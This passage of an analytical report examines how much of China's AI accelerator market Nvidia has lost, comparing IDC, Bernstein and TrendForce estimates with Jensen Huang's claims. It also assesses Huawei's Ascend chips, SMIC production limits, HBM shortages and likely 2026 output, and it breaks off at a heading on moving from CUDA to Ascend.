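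The third aim is to give Chinese chipmakers customers. In *Another Chip in the Wall*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Eric Hovagim (2026) argues that American controls "incubated" China's chip industry by giving it a protected home market. But he also mentions Beijing's directive on state-funded data centres and its restrictions on the H200, so by his own account Beijing provides some of that protection. Xiang Ligang, the commentator who criticised Amodei's essay, told the Global Times that as developers adapt their software to Chinese chips, Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington relaxes its rules.

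State outlets have a reason to call the controls a gift to China, because Americans who believe it may want to abandon them. But when Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, the Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". Both reactions can be sincere, because a government can want self-reliance and still object to the short-term squeeze that Hovagim expects to speed it up.

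Supply and industrial policy explain Beijing's conduct better than security does. Officials have been strictest where Chinese chips can do the job or where the state is paying, and more flexible where Chinese chips fall short. They have reportedly set Nvidia's H200s aside for training, and they would hardly let the country's leading AI companies train their most important models on these chips if they believed the chips contained an off switch.

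### Planners and buyers

Chinese technology companies would buy far more from Nvidia if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards, worth about $68 billion, which is more than the $50 billion Huang estimated for the whole Chinese market. The total probably overstates demand, because Nvidia had warned that it could not fill the orders, and customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need.

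Prices on the unofficial market are harder to inflate. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. A server with the newer Blackwell chips, which Americans are not allowed to sell to China at all, cost more than 20 million yuan.

Buyers pay these prices mainly for training. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times that training a flagship model requires thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. A company that switches hardware has to adapt its software and keep data moving quickly between the chips. A chip failure during training can hold up the whole job, but if a chip fails during inference, while answering a customer's question, the operator can send the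 question to another chip. Chen thinks Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks, and officials distinguish between training and inference in roughly the same way.

The companies still prefer Nvidia, judging by their plans for 2027. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, over $4 billion, on Nvidia's chips. After Washington's new rules, it was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, which would leave at least half for Nvidia, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said of the American rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Moonshot AI, a start-up that rents chips abroad, warned that each major release might take more than a year instead of six months.

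When these companies buy Chinese chips, they don't all want to buy from Huawei. Tencent expects Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier but may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and on Huawei's and Cambricon's. These companies have an interest in a Chinese chip industry, but not necessarily in the one planners would build around Huawei. This is also a reason to think Huang meant China's chipmakers in general, and not just Huawei, when he said Nvidia had conceded the market to "them".

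Officials could satisfy both sides by tying foreign purchases to Chinese ones, for example by requiring companies to buy one Ascend for every H200. If an Ascend 910C did 60% of an H200's work, a company that bought 100,000 of each would have the computing power of about 160,000 H200s. The 60% figure is a rough assumption, because DeepSeek's researchers got it by comparing the 910C with the H100 on inference. The company would get its training chips, and Huawei would get a large order from a customer whose engineers had to learn its software.

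The arrangement works less well if Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make. Buyers would be unable to find extra Ascends to match their H200s, so the rule would act as an import quota that rises with Chinese production. If Chinese factories made a million accelerators in a year, buyers could import up to a million H200s.

Beijing has been much stricter than that. The H200 terms reported in 2026 distinguished between training and inference, and between the mainland and Hong Kong, but set no ratio. The total was fewer than 200,000 chips, a fifth of what a one-for-one rule would allow in this example. The closest Beijing came to a ratio was its reported instruction in August 2025 that data centres get at least half of their chips from Chinese makers. Within three months, state-funded projects had to get all of their chips from Chinese makers. So far the compromise has served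 the planners better than the buyers, who received some useful training chips while most of the stock stayed in Hong Kong.

### If Washington lifted its controls

Nvidia's spokespeople no longer blame Washington alone. Asked about the RTX Pro 5500 in September, one cited both outdated American controls and "China's own limits on US imports", The News International reported. Even if the United States lifted its controls, China's state-funded data centres would still have to use Chinese chips, and private companies would still need permission for large purchases.

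Beijing's recent decisions allow a rough estimate of what Nvidia could sell. If officials let in 200,000 training chips a year at $25,000 each, Nvidia's sales would be $5 billion. One person told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might receive only 5 to 10% of the workstation cards they had asked for. On orders for six million cards, that share would add $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion if Beijing approved every card. Together these sales would total $8 billion to $12 billion, or about a fifth of Huang's $50 billion estimate of the market.

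The true figure could easily be higher at first. Chinese companies are short of chips, and without American controls Nvidia could offer them Blackwells, which are more useful to them than H200s and which Chinese makers cannot yet match. Chinese officials approved workstation cards because of a shortage and might approve Blackwells for the same reason. But they would have no reason to expect the new American policy to last, and every year of growth in Chinese production would make it easier for them to refuse. A third of the market for a few years seems possible, but not the 95% that Huang remembers, because Beijing would have to give up its aim of supplying its own chips. Beijing would more likely let companies buy from Nvidia mainly for training, and only while Chinese chips were too scarce or too weak for the work.

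## How much of the Chinese market Nvidia has lost

In an October 2025 interview, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He also called the company "100% out of China", as Ma reported. In August 2026, Nvidia stated in a filing that it was effectively excluded from China's data centre computing market. Yet IDC found that 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 were Nvidia's, more than any other company's.

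That gap is too wide for rough estimation to explain. Huang's statement and the filing covered what Nvidia could sell to Chinese data centres, while IDC counted chips that reached the Chinese market. Both can be true, but they support very different versions of the claim that Nvidia has ceded the market.

### What IDC counted

IDC's report covers data centre accelerators that companies use to train and run AI models. TechNode gives unit figures for Nvidia and Huawei, and percentages for four smaller Chinese makers. The total of 2.008 million chips comes from AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment site's summary of the same report. AdValorem is a weaker source, but its total fits, since 678,000 is 33.8% of 2.008 million. The approximate figures in this table come from multiplying the percentages by that total.

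| Maker | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share of chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | about 380,000 | 19% |

The last row is large. IDC tracks 11 Chinese makers, so it includes six smaller ones as well as foreign suppliers such as AMD.

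IDC did not say whether Nvidia's 34% share includes its banned Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If it does, part of that share consists of chips that entered China illegally. If it doesn't, Nvidia's actual share was higher than 34%, because Blackwell servers are on sale in China's unofficial market.

According to the report, non-GPU accelerators, which are designed for AI from the start rather than adapted from graphics processors, also outsold GPUs in China for the first time, by 1.016 million units to 991,000. AdValorem and Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) both report the 1.016 million figure. The shift matters for Huang's argument about software because CUDA runs only on Nvidia's GPUs.

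### A steep fall, but not to zero

Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier, which implies that it shipped about 1.21 million cards in the first half of 2025. For the whole of 2025, IDC also found that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of roughly 4 million accelerator cards in China, or 55%, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Huawei shipped about 812,000 that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If IDC counted the same products in both reports, subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year totals gives the figures for the second half of 2025.

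| Chips shipped in China | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 1.21 million | just over 300,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 990,000 | about 500,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 |

Huang's "zero" remark in October 2025 was plainly wrong as a description of the chips arriving in China. Almost a million Nvidia accelerators seem to have reached Chinese buyers in the half-year centered on that month.

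Huang's 95% figure is harder to check because he gave no year for it and did not say whether he meant chips or revenue. The figure is plausible for the years before the first export controls of 2022, because Chinese chipmakers were small then.

Nvidia no longer had 95% of the market just before the H20 order of April 2025. AdValorem reports that non-GPU shipments grew by about 80% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which implies about 560,000 in the first half of 2025. Nvidia shipped 1.21 million chips in that half, so its share was at most 68%, and lower once other companies' GPUs are counted. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely for the first three months of that period, so it had lost much of its lead while it still had a legal data centre chip to sell. "95% to zero" makes a decline of several years sound like a single sudden loss.

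### Other estimates put Nvidia lower

Two other research firms put Nvidia's share much lower than IDC does. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. It expected Nvidia to fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei to reach about 50%, ABC News reported. Taipei-based TrendForce forecasts that all foreign suppliers together will have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

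| Estimate | What it measures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia's share of chips shipped | 55% | 34% (first half) |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market (unit not stated) | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market (unit not stated) | about 40% | about 8% (forecast) |

IDC and TrendForce give different estimates of Nvidia's share, but in both series the 2026 share is 38% smaller than the 2025 share. The estimates most likely differ because the two firms count different products, since a gap this size already existed in 2025, before either had to forecast.

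Bernstein's forecast is harder to reconcile with IDC's count. If Bernstein's 8% is a share of revenue, it fits IDC's 34% of chips only if Nvidia's average chip sells for about a sixth of the price of everyone else's. That could happen only if most of the Nvidia chips were cheap gaming or workstation cards. Bernstein may instead have counted only what Nvidia itself could legally sell in China, which is closer to Huang's meaning. Its 8% was also a forecast for the full year, while IDC's 34% is a count for six months.

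Estimates differ on whether Nvidia or Huawei leads. Antonia Hmaidi, who studies semiconductors at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, told the Associated Press in June that Huawei now "leads domestically". Bernstein's forecast also puts Huawei ahead, but by IDC's count, Nvidia was still ahead by 106,000 chips. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that China's AI build-out was giving Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon a larger role in a market Nvidia once dominated.

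### How Nvidia can be shut out and still lead in chips

Licensed sales of data centre chips account for very little of IDC's figure. Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 licences by 20 May 2026, and H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July. One per cent of that quarter's $89.0 billion is $890 million, or about 36,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Even if all of them had arrived by the end of June, they would be about 5% of the 678,000 that IDC counted.

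Some of the other 95% probably came from chips that Nvidia does not classify as data centre products. Chinese companies have put workstation and gaming cards into servers to run AI models. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes one such card, a Blackwell gaming product that Nvidia introduced in August 2025 to comply with American rules. Nvidia marketed it to gamers and 3D animators, but AI buyers who could not get an H200 used it as a substitute. China stopped issuing import permits for it on 15 May 2026, so buyers could have imported it for most of the half-year. It is unclear whether IDC counts gaming cards that are used in data centres.

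Nvidia hoped to ship one to two million RTX 6000D workstation chips to China by the end of 2025 and bring in more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025). It very likely fell well short after the internet regulator made companies cancel their orders. But IDC's count for late 2025 is so high that some cards of this sort probably reached China.

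Older stock may account for more. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the weeks before the April 2025 order, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 each. Server makers and distributors could have held some of these for months before delivering them. If IDC counts a chip when the finished server reaches its buyer, a chip Nvidia sold in early 2025 could appear in IDC's 2026 figures. The rest would be restricted chips that came in through other countries or smugglers, and nobody has published a reliable split between these sources.

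A share of shipments counts only new chips, but Chinese companies still use the ones they bought earlier. IDC's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about 6.0 million chips, of which about 2.9 million, or 48%, were Nvidia's and 23% were Huawei's. Including chips from earlier years, when Nvidia's lead was greater, would raise its share of the accelerators in use in China further. An engineer at a Chinese AI company could therefore still use Nvidia hardware every day in 2026, even though Huang told investors to expect nothing from China.

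Nvidia did make some licensed sales to China later in 2026. It shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter to October, about a fifth of what buyers would spend in three months in a market worth $50 billion a year. These sales were short-lived, but they are inconsistent with a market share of zero.

The gap between Nvidia's accounts and the number of its chips in China may widen in 2027, because Nvidia could book its RTX Pro 5500 cards as workstation sales and still report no data centre revenue from China. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* reports that buyers want the card mainly for inference and that commercial deliveries should begin in the first quarter. Nvidia has signalled that it can make at most three million worldwide that year, since it plans to give most of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data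 centre generation. If Chinese customers receive 5 to 10% of the six million cards they ordered, 300,000 to 600,000 would reach China. In a market the size of 2025's, that would be 7.5 to 15% of all chips shipped.

Bloomberg's sources expect Nvidia to deliver only tens of thousands of the cards, about 1% of the orders, over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

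### Share of chips and share of compute

IDC counts a gaming-class card and an H200 as one chip each, although the H200 may do many times as much work. A company's share of chips can therefore differ greatly from its share of computing power.

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that Chinese buyers receive 1,000,000 chips, of which 340,000 are Nvidia's and 660,000 are local, and that each Nvidia chip does twice the work of a local one. If a local chip does one unit of work, Nvidia's chips do 680,000 units and the local chips do 660,000. Nvidia's share of compute is then:

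680,000 ÷ (680,000 + 660,000) ≈ 51%

Nvidia would have about a third of the chips and just over half of the compute. But the compute share depends heavily on the assumption that Nvidia's chips are twice as fast. That multiple might be too low if the chips are smuggled Blackwells, and much too high if they are H20s.

DeepSeek's tests suggest that an Ascend 910C does about 60% of an H200's work. An H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, so it would do only about a quarter of the work of a 910C. In the table, Nvidia's share of chips stays at 34%, and only the assumed performance of an H20 relative to a 910C changes.

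| Work done by an Nvidia chip, compared with a local chip | Example | Nvidia's share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | H20s against Ascend 910Cs | 11% |
| The same | | 34% |
| 1.67 times | H200s against Ascend 910Cs | 46% |
| Twice | The illustration above | 51% |

The first row understates the H20, which performs better at inference. The third row probably overstates the compute from local chips, because many Chinese accelerators are weaker than the 910C. Even so, the range from 11% to 51% is too wide for IDC's report to show who supplies most of China's new compute. To show that, IDC would have to publish the mix of Nvidia products behind its figure.

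If companies save their remaining Nvidia chips for training, those chips may matter more than one would expect from their number. According to Li's headline, Nvidia leads in training, which is consistent with what Chinese officials have reportedly told companies to do with H200s.

### The projects Reuters found

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 150 of Chinese buyers' procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and corporate disclosures. It found computing projects and equipment agreements built around Nvidia's restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips, with a combined reported value of more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion). AsiaOne carried the results on 14 November.

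The projects range from rich coastal cities to remote western provinces, and the buyers include universities, regional computing centres and ventures with local government backing. Reporters have also covered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but these projects show that demand for Nvidia's chips goes well beyond the largest internet companies. This is awkward for Beijing because some of these buyers are close to the state, which has been telling others to buy Chinese chips.

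Some of the facilities were already running on restricted chips, but the 23 billion yuan includes planned investment and signed contracts as well as finished installations. One site in Gansu, in the northwest, expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, and Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. The total also includes buildings, power systems and other infrastructure, so the amount for chips must be considerably smaller.

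By a rough calculation, these projects could explain only a small part of the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted in six months. If the whole 23 billion yuan had been spent on servers with eight H200s each, which is unrealistic, it would have bought about 3,800 servers, containing about 31,000 chips, at the unofficial October 2026 price of about 6 million yuan per server. At a third of that price, roughly what such a server cost a year earlier, it would have bought about 92,000 chips.

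The review cannot measure Nvidia's market share, because Reuters searched for projects that named Nvidia's chips and did not count comparable projects that planned to use Huawei's. Private companies don't have to announce what they buy, so public notices also show little about their purchases. The review doesn't establish how any of the chips reached China or whether they got there legally. An H800 could have arrived legally before the October 2023 rules, and some Chinese companies received licensed H200s in 2026. Reuters found no link between these projects and Megaspeed.

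The documents show that Chinese institutions were still planning data centres around Nvidia's hardware a year after Huang said the company was entirely out of the country, so his "zero" cannot be taken completely literally.

### Largely ceded, but to several companies

Huang's cautious statement in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market is much more accurate than his figure of zero. For direct sales of data centre accelerators, it was accurate when he said it, and Nvidia's accounts support it. It is reasonably accurate even on IDC's count, which is the least favourable to him. If Nvidia did start with 95% of chips, a fall to 34% means it has lost almost two-thirds of its share.

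In the first half of 2026, Nvidia was still China's largest single supplier of AI chips by number of chips, and possibly by a wider margin in compute. Huang's claim is therefore wrong if it means that China has stopped using Nvidia's chips, and his statements about lost sales are poor evidence of how much American technology Chinese developers have.

The claim that Nvidia ceded the market to Huawei needs more correction, because Huawei gained less than half of the share Nvidia lost. Nvidia's share of chips shipped fell by 21 percentage points between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Huawei gained more than any other company, but its share rose by only 8 points, from about 20% to 28%. Other suppliers gained the remaining 13 points. Bernstein forecasts a much larger loss for Nvidia but a similar pattern, with Nvidia losing about 32 points, Huawei gaining about 10, and other suppliers gaining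 about 22.

Huawei looks somewhat stronger when measured by chips shipped. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by at most 272,000, about half as much. Most of that growth came in 2025, and Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 14% higher than in the previous six months.

Some smaller companies grew faster. Cambricon shipped about 116,000 chips in 2025 and roughly 100,000 in the first half of 2026. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, also shipped 116,000 in 2025 and was on course for about 160,000 in 2026. T-Head, the second-largest Chinese maker in 2025 with 265,000 chips, shipped at nearly the same pace in 2026. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier.

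Some of Nvidia's biggest former customers now design their own replacement chips. TrendForce expects chips designed by Chinese internet companies to take 23% of the AI server market in 2026, up from 20%. It expects the share held by specialist Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to rise from 46% to 56%. A company like Alibaba has little reason to give the business it has taken in-house to Huawei, or to return it to Nvidia if the rules change.

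## Whether Huawei can supply what China needs

Chinese chipmakers have taken most of the sales that Nvidia lost, but a company can lead a market just because its customers cannot buy anything better. Wccftech's *Jensen Huang Warns It Would Be “Foolish” to Underestimate Huawei’s Rapid Rise* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Huang called Nvidia "miles ahead of its competitors". He added that it would be foolish to underestimate Huawei, which had mastered 5G and could make excellent smartphones. In May 2026, however, he said that China had "all the chips they need". Huawei's engineering supports the earlier warning, but the company produces far fewer chips than China needs.

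### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips

Huawei's current accelerator is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said the processor would perform 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. By the American measure, TPP, both give the same total:

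1,000 × 8 = 2,000 × 4 = 8,000

That is about half of the H200's 15,832. Nvidia's B300, its leading Blackwell chip, performs 13,500 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, so its TPP is 6.75 times the Ascend's:

13,500 × 4 = 54,000

The last column of this table gives the time each chip needs to read Llama 2 70B's 70 GB of weights once.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB |
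|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 44 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 18 ms |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15 ms |
| B300 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 9 ms |

Industry analysts cited by ABC News consider the 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. That is fair for the 950DT's memory, which is slightly larger than the H200's and 83% as fast. It is not fair for the processor, or for the 950PR's memory, which is only a third as fast as the H200's.

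Huawei designed the 950PR for work that depends less on memory speed, such as prefill, the stage when a chatbot processes the text it is given. The chip can process many words of a long document together, so it doesn't have to read the model's weights from memory separately for each word. Writing the answer needs fast memory, and Huawei intends the 950DT for that stage and for training.

Chinese companies spent most of 2026 without a large supply of Huawei's newest training chip, the 950DT. According to 虎嗅网, Xu told reporters in September 2026 that systems built on the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume at the end of the year or early in 2027. He said the 950PR was already on the market, but in fairly small numbers.

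The next chip, the Ascend 960, should have twice the 950's processing performance, with a TPP of about 16,000, just above the H200's. Xu's 2025 roadmap scheduled it for the last quarter of 2027, but a year later Huawei moved the training version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027 and set the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB per second, twice the H200's, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei plans to double processing performance again with the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028. Its TPP would be about 32,000, still well below that of the B300, which Nvidia already sells.

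Huang was therefore right that Nvidia is far ahead. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the processing performance of Huawei's by 2027, and it puts Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030. But Huang was also right to warn against dismissing Huawei. Its 950DT has more than three times the processing performance of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China in 2023, and the same memory bandwidth.

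### Thousands of chips in one machine

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by using more of them and linking them with unusually fast connections. In its largest systems, called SuperPoDs, the chips exchange data so quickly that software can treat them as a single computer. The first SuperPoD, launched in March 2025, links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 GPUs. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

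Slow links leave chips idle while they wait for one another's results. Xu says a GPU in Nvidia's 72-chip system can exchange 1.8 TB per second with others in its rack, but only 0.2 TB per second with GPUs in other racks. For Huawei, he puts the speed between racks at up to 0.8 TB per second. Huawei uses one communication protocol throughout, so data does not go through a slow translation step when it leaves a rack.

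Huawei can build a more powerful machine than Nvidia's NVL144, a system planned for 2026, but only by using many more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD will join up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, which take up 1,000 square metres. In his 2025 speech, Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor does about 8.5 times as much as an Ascend. Nvidia counted two processors in every chip when it named the system, so the gap per chip is about 17 times, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

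Needing so many chips per system is a serious drawback when chips are scarce. In Xu's roadmap, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD joined 15,488 chips. The version Huawei announced in September 2026 joins 4,096, a cut that experts linked to shortages of factory capacity and HBM, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Each 960 chip should match two 950 chips, so the smaller system would have about the same processing power as a full Atlas 950.

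Using more chips also takes more electricity. A data centre needs two Ascend 950s to match the H200's processing performance and nearly seven to match the B300's, and it has to power the links between them as well. For the 960 system, Huawei replaced 48,000 conventional optical modules, which carry data between chips as light, with 5,500 of its own design. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Spread over 4,096 chips, the saving is about 134 watts each. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the older links would have added considerably to the system's power use.

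Huang thinks China can use inefficient chips because it has power to spare. A national surplus is less useful if the grid cannot deliver enough of it to one place. Liao Heng, chief scientist at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, told reporters that about 200,000 chips was a fairly conservative size for a single data centre campus, given the design of its power supply. 200,000 of the 950DTs have about the same TPP as 101,000 H200s, which is a little over a third of the TPP of Colossus, the xAI data centre that McGuire used for comparison.

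### From wafer to finished chip

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's newest processors. Chip factories project patterns of light onto silicon to mark out circuits, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for its most advanced chips. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, and exposes some layers several times to get fine enough lines. The extra steps slow production, raise costs and create more chances for error.

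Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation, fits 224 million into the same area. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and it doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

Huawei's phones need the same scarce chipmaking capacity as its AI chips. According to Huxiu, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that China could not yet make enough advanced semiconductors to meet growing demand, though Huawei had enough for its current phone production plans. He acknowledged that Chinese factories still relied on DUV machines while EUV machines were under development.

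Not every chip on a wafer works. A wafer has scattered defects, and a single one can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that becomes a processor. If the defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly:

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Larger dies are more likely to be defective because each has more room for a defect. The 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working dies from SMIC.

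The next table shows why that could be sensible, using an invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre. Huawei says its 384-chip system performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is about 781 trillion per chip. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives the 910C a TPP of about 12,500.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per 300 mm wafer, ignoring waste at the edge | 106 | 177 |
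| Share of good dies | 26% | 45% |
| Finished chips per wafer, at two dies each | 14 | 40 |
| TPP per chip | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| TPP per wafer | 175,000 | 320,000 |

The newer 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, but in this example a wafer of 950s provides about 80% more processing power than a wafer of 910Cs. A single 950 can also be faster for some jobs because Huawei added support for 8-bit decimal numbers. A developer who uses them gets 1,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 781 trillion at 16 bits on the 910C.

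Memory limits Huawei's production in 2026 even more than processors do, according to Epoch AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make, and Chinese companies are about two generations behind the leaders in it. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was only beginning to increase its output at the start of the year. Epoch AI calculated how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support.

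| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese HBM supports only 16% of these chips. Foreign HBM supports about a third of them, and over 40% of their combined processing power, because the 910C has more processing power per chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

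Huang may be right that China has plenty of HBM2, but it is of limited use to Huawei. Most of Huawei's stockpile was HBM2E, an improved version that can be used to make more 910Cs but does not fit the 950DT. For the 950PR, Huawei chose memory it could get. Xu calls it low-cost HBM, but Reuters' sources say it is traditional DDR memory, and Epoch AI thinks an apparent photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

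In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor dies and the memory close together on a base with thousands of fine connections. One bad connection can waste all the good parts in the package, so a failure wastes more as packages grow. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, so Huawei has to get most of the extra performance from larger dies or more of them, which means a larger package. A 960 may do the work of two 950s, but if it also needs about twice as much silicon, SMIC cannot produce much more computing power from the same number of wafers.

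### How many chips Huawei will make in 2026

Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output range from 600,000 to 1.5 million, partly because they cover different chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double that year's output. Analysts quoted in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* called the plan unconfirmed. Bloomberg's report also gave a total of up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for 800,000 chips. The projections included dies already in stock and Huawei's own guesses about yields, according to the Bloomberg text on IEEE ComSoc's technology blog.

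The widely repeated figure of 750,000 is a shipping target for the 950PR chip alone, not Huawei's whole output. It comes from two people who spoke to Reuters in March 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, but Epoch AI used the 750,000 target in its calculation.

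Going by TPP, a 910C has 0.79 times the computing power of an H100, and a 950 has 0.51 times, so these figures can be converted into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the processing power of 23 million H100s. The IDC row is calculated from twice Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year, assuming the same mix of chips as Epoch AI.

| Basis | Ascend chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s | Share of Nvidia's output |
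|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 910C only | 600,000 | 470,000 | 2.1% |
| Reuters, 950PR only | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| IDC's first-half count, doubled | 1.14 million | 670,000 | 2.9% |
| Epoch AI, all Ascends | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |

To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. That is possible because Huawei planned to ship most of its 950PRs in those months. But in September Xu still described their volume as fairly small, so a total between 1.1 and 1.5 million seems more likely than a higher one. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 6% of Nvidia's at most.

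Huawei does not have to match Nvidia's worldwide supply to meet China's needs, so Liao's account of Chinese demand is a better test. He expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion weights within two years, each needing a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips. Together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million training chips. Epoch AI estimates 320,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026, enough for about one and a half of those clusters. A post on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, gives a production goal of only about 100,000. The post is weak evidence, but its figure fits better with Xu's statement that volume shipments would begin around the end of the year.

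### Moving from CUDA to Ascend

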